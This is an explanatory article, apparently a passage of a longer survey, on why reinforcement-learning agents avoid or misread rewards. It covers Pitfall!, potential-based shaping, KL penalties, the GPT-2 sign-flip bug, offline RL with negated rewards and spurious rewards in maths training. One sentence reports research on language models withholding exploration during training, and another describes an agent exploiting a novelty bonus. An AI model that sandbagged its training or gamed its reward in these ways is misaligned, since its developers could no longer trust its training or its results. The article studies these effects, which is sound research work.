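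These priors were designed to be perverse, and the results do not show that a typical prior would cause such behaviour. A milder problem can arise without a perverse prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of these agents, explains that such an agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward. Leike and Hutter's remedies include an extra exploration component, a drive to gain knowledge, and optimism about the environment.

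### When acting costs more than resting

Small, reliable penalties can also teach an agent to stop exploring before it has found any reward. Suppose a treasure worth 10 lies at the end of 20 junctions. At each junction, the agent can rest without penalty or make one of two moves, each with a penalty of 0.01. One move leads onwards and the other leads back to the start. Going straight to the treasure earns 10 − 20 × 0.01 = 9.8.

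An agent that moves at random makes about two moves before it goes wrong, for a total penalty of 0.02. It reaches the treasure in about one attempt in a million, so its expected reward from the treasure is about 0.00001 per attempt, and the penalty is roughly 2,000 times as large. Resting is therefore the better choice for an agent that will move at random, and almost all of the agent's experience supports that choice.

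Once the agent has learned to rest, it also explores less. With ε at 0.1, it moves a tenth as often as a random agent, so it will take about ten times as long to find the treasure by chance.

The Atari game *Pitfall!* is the best-known case. The player runs through a jungle of 255 screens in search of 32 treasures, and loses points by touching rolling logs or falling down holes. A player who stands still scores zero. For years, nearly all published agents that learned without human demonstrations scored zero or less. Many Atari agents were trained on rewards limited to the range from −1 to +1, so touching a log lowered the agent's reward as much as finding a treasure worth thousands of points raised it.

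It is hard to say how much the penalties contributed to this failure, because the treasures are also very far apart. Many of the same agents also failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game with rare rewards, which doesn't take points away. Random network distillation, a 2018 method that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, made good progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* but found no treasure in *Pitfall!*. This is consistent with the penalties making *Pitfall!* harder, but the longer distances between rewards could also explain it.

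Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged almost 60,000 points in *Pitfall!* using some built-in knowledge of the game. It records places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there with random actions. Because this search doesn't rely on a learned policy, penalties can't teach it to stop moving. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari benchmark, including *Pitfall!*. It combined novelty bonuses with a mechanism that adjusted how much it explored.

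A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by penalising time instead of movement. In Jensen's cliff grid, every ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, which encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly, and standing still would not avoid the penalty. But this can backfire if the agent expects to wander for more than 100 steps without finding the goal, because it would then receive a smaller total penalty by walking off the cliff.

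### When finishing costs more than waiting

Novelty bonuses reward an agent for exploring, which can counteract small penalties. If a bonus lasts too long, however, the agent may avoid the reward in order to keep collecting it. Suppose an agent stands at an exit. Leaving pays 1 and ends the episode, while staying inside pays a bonus of 0.02 per step. With γ at 0.99, staying for ever is worth

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

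which is twice the reward for leaving. Each step of delay reduces the value of the final reward by 1%, or 0.01, and earns 0.02. In general, waiting pays whenever the bonus per step exceeds (1 − γ) × the final reward. An agent that gives more weight to the future is therefore easier to distract. With γ at 0.999, any bonus above 0.001 is enough.

A bonus that fades only delays the agent. If the agent gets 0.02 divided by the square root of the number of steps it has spent inside, the bonus falls to 0.01 at the fourth step, and after that the agent does better to leave. Bonuses that don't fade cause more trouble. Some methods reward an agent for seeing things it can't predict, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which such an agent became "addicted" to a screen showing random images. Random images stay unpredictable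 however long the agent watches. A programmer training an agent to play *Pokémon* ran into a natural version of this problem with the game's bushes.

Such an agent is goal-averse with respect to the reward as written, because it repeatedly turns down the exit. But its behaviour is optimal for the total of reward and bonus, so more training won't help.

One remedy is to make the bonus smaller, here below 0.01 per step, but that also weakens the incentive to explore. Another is to reduce it to zero during training. A more elegant solution, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is to pay the bonus in a form that cannot change which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the following bonus for moving from s to s′:

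F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

When the discounted rewards are added up, all the intermediate potentials cancel. Suppose an interesting room has a potential of 1, the start and the exit have a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent gets 0.99 for entering the room from the start, −0.01 for each extra step inside, and −1 for moving from the room to the exit. The discounted total is exactly 0 however long the agent stays. The agent still gets an immediate reward for entering, but it gains nothing overall by remaining there.

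Forbes and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it collected the reward while moving towards the goal and lost nothing while moving away. A potential-based bonus would have penalised it for moving away, cancelling the reward.

If the episode runs out of time while the agent is in a room with a potential of 2, nothing cancels the last term. After ten steps at a γ of 0.99, the agent keeps 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.8, which is more than the reward for leaving. Setting the potential to 0 at the final step, wherever the agent is, removes this advantage. Forbes and colleagues credit this correction to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

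Potential-based bonuses can also make the best action easy to identify. If Φ equals V*, the best action in every state has a new value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative value. For the walker ten places from the food, a step towards the food would be worth 0 and a step away would be worth −0.60. Ng and colleagues found that this choice of Φ sped up learning in a grid, but a designer who already knows V* has little need to train an agent.

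The original proof covers potentials that depend only on the current state, but a novelty bonus also depends on what the agent has seen before. Forbes and colleagues extend the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's history, and give a method for converting existing bonuses into this form. They tested it on a cliff grid and on DoorKey, a small grid with a locked door. The converted bonuses stopped agents from settling on inferior policies, and sometimes sped up training. The method works only for bonuses that do not depend on what the agent does later, which excludes most bonuses for keeping options open. The proof shows only that a converted bonus does not change which policies are best, so an agent may still fail to find one of them.

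### Why avoidance is hard to unlearn

When an agent avoids a reward, for whatever reason, the avoidance becomes harder to correct. In the extreme case, the hot stove effect, the agent never tries the better option again. Most learned policies give every action at least a small probability, but the smaller that probability, the more slowly the agent learns.

For an agent with two actions, one can calculate this exactly. Many methods adjust a policy directly instead of learning values first. Let the agent take the better action with probability p, where

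p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

and training adjusts the number θ. The policy-gradient method, whose formula Rawat sets out, changes θ after each action in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. For the better action, this slope is 1 − p, and the agent takes that action with probability p. For the other action, the slope is −p, and the agent takes it with probability 1 − p. If the rewards are r₁ and r₀, the average change is proportional to

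p × (1 − p) × r₁ − (1 − p) × p × r₀ = (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The last column of the table shows roughly how many average updates the agent needs to reach p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward difference of 1.

| Starting probability of the better action | p(1 − p) | How many times weaker than at 0.5 | Updates needed to reach 0.5 |
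|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 25 | 1,080 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 250 | 10,100 |

Each time the starting probability falls by a factor of ten, recovery takes roughly ten times as long. Real training is also noisier than these averages. At p = 0.001, a batch of 100 tries has a 90% chance of not including the better action, and such a batch contains no information about how good that action is.

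The same factor also slows changes to a policy that reliably seeks reward, so it preserves good behaviour too. It is harmful only when the agent has settled on the wrong action.

Many designers add a bonus for randomness to keep an agent exploring, but its effect on θ also contains the factor p(1 − p), so it works best if it prevents p from becoming small in the first place. Two other remedies avoid this factor. The natural policy gradient divides each update by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to θ, which here is also p(1 − p), so the average update no longer shrinks. The agent must still try the better action occasionally. Training on demonstrations works even if the agent never tries that action itself. It raises the log-probability of the demonstrated action, whose slope with respect to θ is 1 − p. At p = 0.001 the slope is 0.999, a thousand times the factor in the policy gradient.

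An agent may fail to try an action for reasons other than earlier losses. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can be made to withhold exploration during training.

A KL penalty, which keeps a new policy close to a reference policy, can preserve avoidance even if training runs for ever. Fox and colleagues derive the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each action's reference probability by an exponential of its value and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a single choice between two actions, this gives

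p / (1 − p) = [p_ref / (1 − p_ref)] × exp(reward difference / penalty weight)

Suppose the reference policy takes the better action 1% of the time, and the reward difference is twice the penalty weight. The right-hand side is (0.01 / 0.99) × e², or about 0.075, so p is about 7%. That is seven times the reference probability, but the agent still takes the worse action 93% of the time. A random agent would take it half the time, so the fully trained agent remains strongly goal-averse.

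| Reward difference divided by penalty weight | Best p, reference probability 1% | Best p, reference probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 5% |
| 6 | 80% | 29% |

With a reference probability of 1%, the agent stops being averse only when the reward difference reaches about 4.6 times the penalty weight. With a thousand actions, the neutral point is 0.1%, so an agent that took the best action 7% of the time would be clearly goal-directed.

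The aversion in this example comes from the reference policy, and the penalty prevents training from removing it. A designer can use a smaller penalty weight, reduce the weight during training as G-learning does, or choose a different reference policy. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, only choosing a different reference policy will work, because multiplying zero by any exponential still gives zero.

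## Training on a negated or incorrect reward

If a designer accidentally multiplies the reward by minus one, an agent that maximises the negated reward should in theory minimise the true return. This happened to a language model at OpenAI in 2019. But when researchers later negated the reward for simulated robots that learned from recorded data, many of the robots still behaved well.

### A sign error in GPT-2

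The OpenAI team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People looked at four continuations at a time and picked the happiest. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score r. GPT-2 then wrote continuations of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

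total reward = r − w × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability of the continuation under the model being trained, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The second term is a KL penalty, weighted by w, that keeps the model's output close to natural language.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. Raters had been instructed to treat explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, so this text received the lowest scores. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

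The output was fluent because the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues remark that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if the first reversal applied to the total reward, including the KL penalty, which would have become a bonus for unnatural text. A second reversal of only the KL term would then have made it a penalty again. The paper doesn't print the faulty code, so this explanation is a reconstruction, but it matches the result.

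| What the code reverses | Total reward | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − w × log(π / ρ) | Happy, natural text |
| The whole total | −r + w × log(π / ρ) | Incoherent text |
| The whole total, then the penalty again | −r − w × log(π / ρ) | Fluent text of the kind raters liked least |

A rough calculation shows that, with the second reversal, the model would be rewarded far more for gibberish than for text the raters disliked. Continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose w is 0.4 and the model always writes the same 24 tokens, each of which had a 1 in 20,000 chance under the original model. In the second row of the table, the bonus for unnatural text would be 0.4 × 24 × ln 20,000, or about 95. The scores r have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so the negated score would add only 4 even for text four standard deviations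 below average.

With the penalty restored, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(−r / w). This is a Boltzmann policy with a negative β, except that it starts from natural language instead of equal probabilities. If one continuation in 1,000 is explicit and scores −4, and everything else scores about 0, then with w at 0.4, explicit text has a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, against about 1 for everything else. Explicit text would therefore make up 96% of the output. With the correct sign, it would appear less than once in 20 million continuations.

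Negating a reward makes whatever scored lowest the new target, so negating a reward for happy text does not necessarily produce sad text. Here, the model wrote explicit content because an instruction meant to keep it out had led raters to score it lowest. The incident was a single accidental run, which Ziegler and colleagues describe in one paragraph without measurements. They suggest that any rater should be able to stop a run, just as workers can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord.

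### Robots trained on the wrong labels

GPT-2 wrote new text throughout training and received a reward for it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the states and actions from standard records of this kind but replaced the rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards.

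Li and colleagues trained around 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about anything the data doesn't cover. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from a sequence of past events and a desired return. For comparison, they also trained agents simply to imitate the recorded actions.

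The first tests used three simulated robots from D4RL, a common set of benchmarks. The hopper has one leg, the walker has two, and the half-cheetah is a running robot whose episodes never end early. All three earn reward for moving forward, and the hopper and walker also earn it for staying upright. On the benchmark's scale, random play scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The table gives scores for ATAC, always measured with the true reward.

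| Robot and data | Policy that collected the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
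| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

"Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data comes from many different policies. On the hopper's medium data, the agent trained on negated rewards did better than the agent trained on true rewards, and far better than the policy that collected the data.

The policy that collected the hopper's random data fell over after 22 steps on average. An agent trained on that data with the true reward lasted 79 steps, and one trained with the negated reward lasted 959. This is surprising because the negated reward penalises the hopper for every step it stays upright, so the obvious way to maximise it is to fall over at once.

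This hopper is goal-averse relative to the labels it learned from, judging by its results. It stays up and collects a large negative total, while a random hopper soon falls and collects only a small one.

### Why leaving the data looks worse than any penalty

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava and otherwise ran until time was up. An agent that reached the key could stay there for ever. They then trained an agent with PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a larger penalty the less often an action appears in the data. The agent learned the same successful route to the key from zero, random and negated rewards, while an agent trained by imitation failed.

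The algorithm first assigns a very low value to anything outside the data, including whatever would have happened after a recording stopped. The Bellman equation then passes this low value back to the actions that led there. Finally, the agent picks the path with the highest estimated value, which is usually the one that stays within the data longest. In this grid, that path ends at the key.

A made-up example shows how this can outweigh a negated reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the algorithm assigns −200 to everything outside the data. Li and colleagues let ATAC's estimates fall this low, which is twice as bad as a reward of −1 at every step forever. The agent can reach the key or the lava after ten steps, or wander until the recording ends after 50 steps. To make the test as hard as possible, suppose also that the key gives its reward at every step once the agent reaches it.

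| Path | Negated reward, outcomes fully known | True reward, pessimistic | Zero reward, pessimistic | Negated reward, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the key, then stay | −90 | +90 | 0 | −90 |
| Wander until time runs out | 0 | −121 | −121 | −121 |
| Into the lava | +0.9 | −180 | −179 | −178 |

An agent that knew what happened after each recording would walk into the lava if trained on the negated reward. The pessimistic agent ranks the three paths in the same order whichever reward it is trained on, because the differences in reward are smaller than the assumed penalty for going outside the data.

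The assumed penalty has to be large enough to make wandering worth less than the key. If the algorithm assigned −100 to the unknown, wandering would be worth about −61 and the key still −90, so an agent with negated rewards would wander.

### Robot arms and running out of time

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task they recorded 110 attempts, ten with a scripted policy and 100 with noise added to that policy's actions. Each attempt ended when it succeeded or after 500 steps. The true rewards lay between −1 and 0. Negating them gave rewards between 0 and 1, so a long failure usually earned a higher total negated reward than a quick success.

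Even so, agents with negated rewards often succeeded. The table shows how often ATAC completed a task with goals it had not seen in training.

| Task | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 58% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Reach a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 27% |
| Insert an object by hand | 39% | 80% | 36% | 61% |
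| Lock a door | 96% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| Close a box | 57% | 20% | 50% | 53% |

The data marked success as a final state where the arm could stay indefinitely, while records of failed attempts stopped without such a state. A pessimistic algorithm therefore treated failure like going outside the data. Less pessimistic methods were more sensitive to the reward labels. For example, negating the reward reduced IQL's success rate at inserting the peg from 60% to 11%.

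This result depends on how the researchers recorded success. The original Meta-World environment doesn't stop when the arm succeeds, so every attempt has the same length. Li and colleagues point out that data collected this way generally wouldn't have the same helpful bias.

### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the labelled reward without ever leaving the data, even though nobody specified that problem. The proof relies on the fact that such an algorithm has to do well for every reward function that matches the labels within the data, including one that imposes a huge penalty for leaving it.

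Whether the agent also does well on the true reward depends on the data. Suppose that, for every wrong reward in a given set, every policy that solves this constrained problem has a true return within m of the best possible. Li and colleagues then say that the data has a positive bias of 1/m. Stated informally, their main theorem is that with enough data, enough pessimism and a large positive bias, an agent trained on any reward in the set will learn a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward, and will rarely enter states or take actions outside the data. The data must also include the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit.

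Data from an optimal policy has an infinite positive bias, because an agent can stay within the data only by copying that policy. Data from poor policies can also have a strong positive bias if longer recordings tend to be better. This was true of the hopper, whose recordings ended when it fell. An agent trained on such data can do much better than the policy that collected it, which imitation alone does not explain.

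The effect weakens when the data contains many ways to survive. The hopper's medium-replay data mixes good and bad policies that all keep going for some time, and ATAC's score on it fell from 101.5 to 48.1 when the rewards were negated. More varied data is normally an advantage, but it makes the agent depend more on the reward. All the half-cheetah's recordings have the same length, so the agent learns little about running well by staying within the data.

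In one case, negating the reward clearly did push the agent towards the opposite behaviour. On the half-cheetah's random data, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and −5.4 with the negated one, while the random policy that collected the data scored −0.1. The agent trained on negated rewards therefore did worse than random and probably ran backwards. The half-cheetah can't fall over, so nothing discouraged running backwards, and the random data would have included motion in both directions.

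The bias in the data can also be harmful. If the recordings favour bad behaviour, even a correct reward may not produce good behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent could absorb social biases from its data, and that changing the reward labels would not easily remove them.

### How much the wrong-reward scores prove

One detail of the experiments makes the results with wrong rewards less surprising. When Li and colleagues changed the rewards for the hopper and walker, they also deleted the recorded steps in which the robot fell. Otherwise an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. But this means that someone who knew which outcomes were bad had removed them from the data.

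Deleting the falls explains some of the differences in score. On the hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and all the data, 18.8 with the true reward and no falls, and 30.5 with negated rewards and no falls, so part of the improvement came from the deletion. The deletion lowered CQL's score. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and all the data, 2.1 with the true reward and no falls, and 14.5 with negated rewards and no falls. Its low score with negated rewards therefore seems to come mostly from the deletion rather than the wrong labels.

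Li and colleagues also tried up to four settings for each algorithm and, for each dataset and kind of label, kept the one that performed best on the true reward. The true reward therefore had a small influence even on agents trained without it.

A designer can use the same effect deliberately. In another test, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, then trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. The ATAC agent stayed within the safety limit in nine tasks. The best specialised method for each task did so in seven, even though those methods used the full data and were given the limit. The approach failed on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where ATAC reached about three to six times the limit.

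### Rewarding a language model for the wrong answer

Later research on language models produced results that look similar but have different causes. Many developers now train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer, usually to a maths problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct reward with several others and measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems.

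| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen models almost three-quarters of the gain that correct ones did. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards in RLVR. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn researchers not to test training methods on a single family of models.

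None of these rewards was negated, so the results do not show that a language model can learn maths from a negated reward. A negated reward would penalise correct answers and treat all wrong answers alike. The wrong-answer reward is given for one particular wrong answer, and the correct answer scores the same as the remaining wrong ones.

The difference matters because of GRPO, the algorithm Shao and colleagues used. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

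advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem. Five are correct, one gives the wrong answer that earns the reward, and two give other wrong answers.

| Response | Advantage, true reward | Advantage, negated reward | Advantage, reward for one wrong answer |
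|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (five) | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| The rewarded wrong answer (one) | −1.29 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Other wrong answers (two) | −1.29 | +1.29 | −0.38 |

Negating the reward reverses the sign of every advantage. The wrong-answer reward lowers the probability of correct responses, but also of most wrong ones. If none of the eight responses gives the chosen wrong answer, their rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A response that gives that wrong answer may contain mostly correct working with one error near the end, and training would then reinforce the correct working too.

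Random rewards do not depend on the response, so every response gets an advantage of zero on average. On a simple analysis, training should therefore not push the model in any particular direction.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues' own explanation is that GRPO's update rule is biased. The rule limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, and the rule then stops pushing it up. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes for rare tokens than for common ones. According to the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, this "clipping bias" can amplify behaviour that was already common before training.

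For Qwen, that behaviour was reasoning in code, in which the model writes a program as part of its answer. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy on MATH-500 rose with it. If this explanation is right, random rewards made the model use its best method more often without teaching it any maths.

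Other evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each problem. Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On a new test that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But if Qwen had memorised the answers, its low initial score needs explaining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

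A later post by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. This supports the view that something already in the model only had to be brought out, but it doesn't show whether that was the ability to solve the problems or the answers themselves.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both the clipping explanation and the idea that memorised answers are the whole explanation. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can contribute to an update, which shrinks with smaller updates and with fewer tokens reaching the clipping limit. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards.

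In their account, clipping instead makes the model more predictable. Researchers measure predictability by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few. An earlier approximation says that one update changes entropy by roughly

−(covariance of a response's log-probability and its advantage)

Random rewards are unrelated to how likely a response is, so this covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. But the approximation ignores clipping, and Chen and colleagues found that with clipping, entropy fell and the model's answers became more confident. Lower entropy wasn't enough to improve performance, and a model that becomes more confident in a bad method will presumably get worse.

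Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that contamination alone can't explain the effect. They propose a reward-misalignment model to explain these gains, starting from how far a spurious reward departs from the true one. *Checking the Checkers* summarises this explanation as model strength, meaning that a stronger model is more likely to benefit. The Llama findings appear to conflict with Shao and colleagues' results, but the two groups used different models, prompts and clipping. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and others, in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

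More recent experiments suggest that the starting model also affects the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When each string came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different, although the rewards were just as uninformative. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards.

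These training inputs contained no maths problems, so the model can't have learned to solve problems from them. The instruction probably prompted it to write in the style of a maths solution, and some of the random updates then reinforced that style. OLMo-2's poor results in earlier studies may therefore be due more to the version and prompt that researchers used than to the model family.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, but its comparison supports the practical conclusion that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

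### What decides whether behaviour follows the sign

A negated reward can reverse an agent's behaviour only if the agent can find out what the new reward favours. GPT-2 could do this because it generated its own data. The hopper's data contained no falls, so it had no way to learn that the negated reward favoured them. The negated reward did produce the opposite behaviour in the half-cheetah, whose random data probably included backward movement.

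When an agent generates its own data, its starting policy determines what it can find. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 2 million continuations. If the original model wrote a certain kind of text once in 22,000 tries, it would produce about 90 examples even without learning, which could be enough for training to build on. A behaviour that the starting policy never produces can't earn a positive or negative reward. *Checking the Checkers* similarly notes that a model too weak to stumble on a flaw in its reward can't learn to exploit it.

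How far the agent can pursue a faulty reward then depends on how much training is allowed to change it. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty in their sentiment runs to allow a divergence of 10 nats (natural-logarithm units) from the original model. This is enough for a model to write only the kind of text that the original wrote once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, tries. If the faulty run had the same target, the penalty kept the text fluent but did little to restrict its content.

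A tighter limit can preserve good behaviour as well as bad. In the earlier example of a KL penalty, a reference policy that took the better action 1% of the time remained goal-averse after training on the true reward. If the reference policy instead takes the better action 99% of the time, and the reward difference is twice the penalty weight, the best policy under a negated reward still takes it 93% of the time. Pessimism in offline learning has a similar effect, except that it keeps the agent within the data instead of close to a particular policy.

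Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward was right. Li and colleagues suggest checking this directly by training the same algorithm again with zero, random and negated rewards. They estimate the positive bias of the data as

best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return from the three wrong rewards)

ATAC's results give a score of about 12 out of a possible 100 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. A high score on the hopper data is little evidence of whether the algorithm can use a reward, because ATAC scored higher on that data with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one.

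## Whether avoidance reveals an opposite goal

An agent that keeps away from food may be trying to get it and failing, or it may want to stay away. In the earlier examples, GPT-2 competently pursued a reversed reward after the sign error, while Hershberger's chicks tried to eat and failed. Someone who saw only the choices, without knowing about the code or the motor that moved the cup, could easily have explained both in the same way.

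Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Researchers mainly want to use it to learn what people want by watching them, because a reward carries over to new situations better than a copied policy does. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) traces the idea to work on control systems in 1964 and its introduction into artificial intelligence to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Early methods assumed that the observed agent was optimal. Later ones mostly assume that it follows a Boltzmann policy with a positive β, so that it makes mistakes but still favours better actions. Under either assumption, the only explanation the method allows for an agent that consistently avoids food is that it dislikes food.

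### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They split the explanation of any behaviour into two parts. The reward R is what the agent is after. The planner p is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the result:

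π = p(R)

The observer is assumed to know the agent's whole policy already, including what the agent would do in situations it has never encountered, so that the task is as easy as possible. Watching the agent for longer therefore can't help.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The 60/40 walker could then have a reward for food, for even-numbered places or for nothing.

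A planner that ignores its reward is a strange explanation, but a more natural one causes the same trouble. For any planner p, define the negative planner −p as the one that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is the return minimiser. A maximiser for which food is worth −1 therefore behaves exactly like a minimiser for which food is worth +1 in every environment, including the line.

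In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out that several rewards often fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data, but that this ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in use. For example, doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but reversing its sign turns the best policy into the worst one. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result about corrupted rewards to show what can happen if a helper makes no further assumptions. Whatever policy it chooses, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward.

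### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle the sign

The obvious response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
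2. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that looks only at the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.
3. Any pair can be turned into its opposite by adding two minus signs, so a pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.
4. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer than the absurd pairs, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

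A preference for simplicity therefore favours absurd explanations over realistic ones, and barely distinguishes an explanation from its opposite. The third step applies to any agent, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth as a conjecture about people. It is weaker for a simple artificial walker, whose rule and reward can be written in a few lines.

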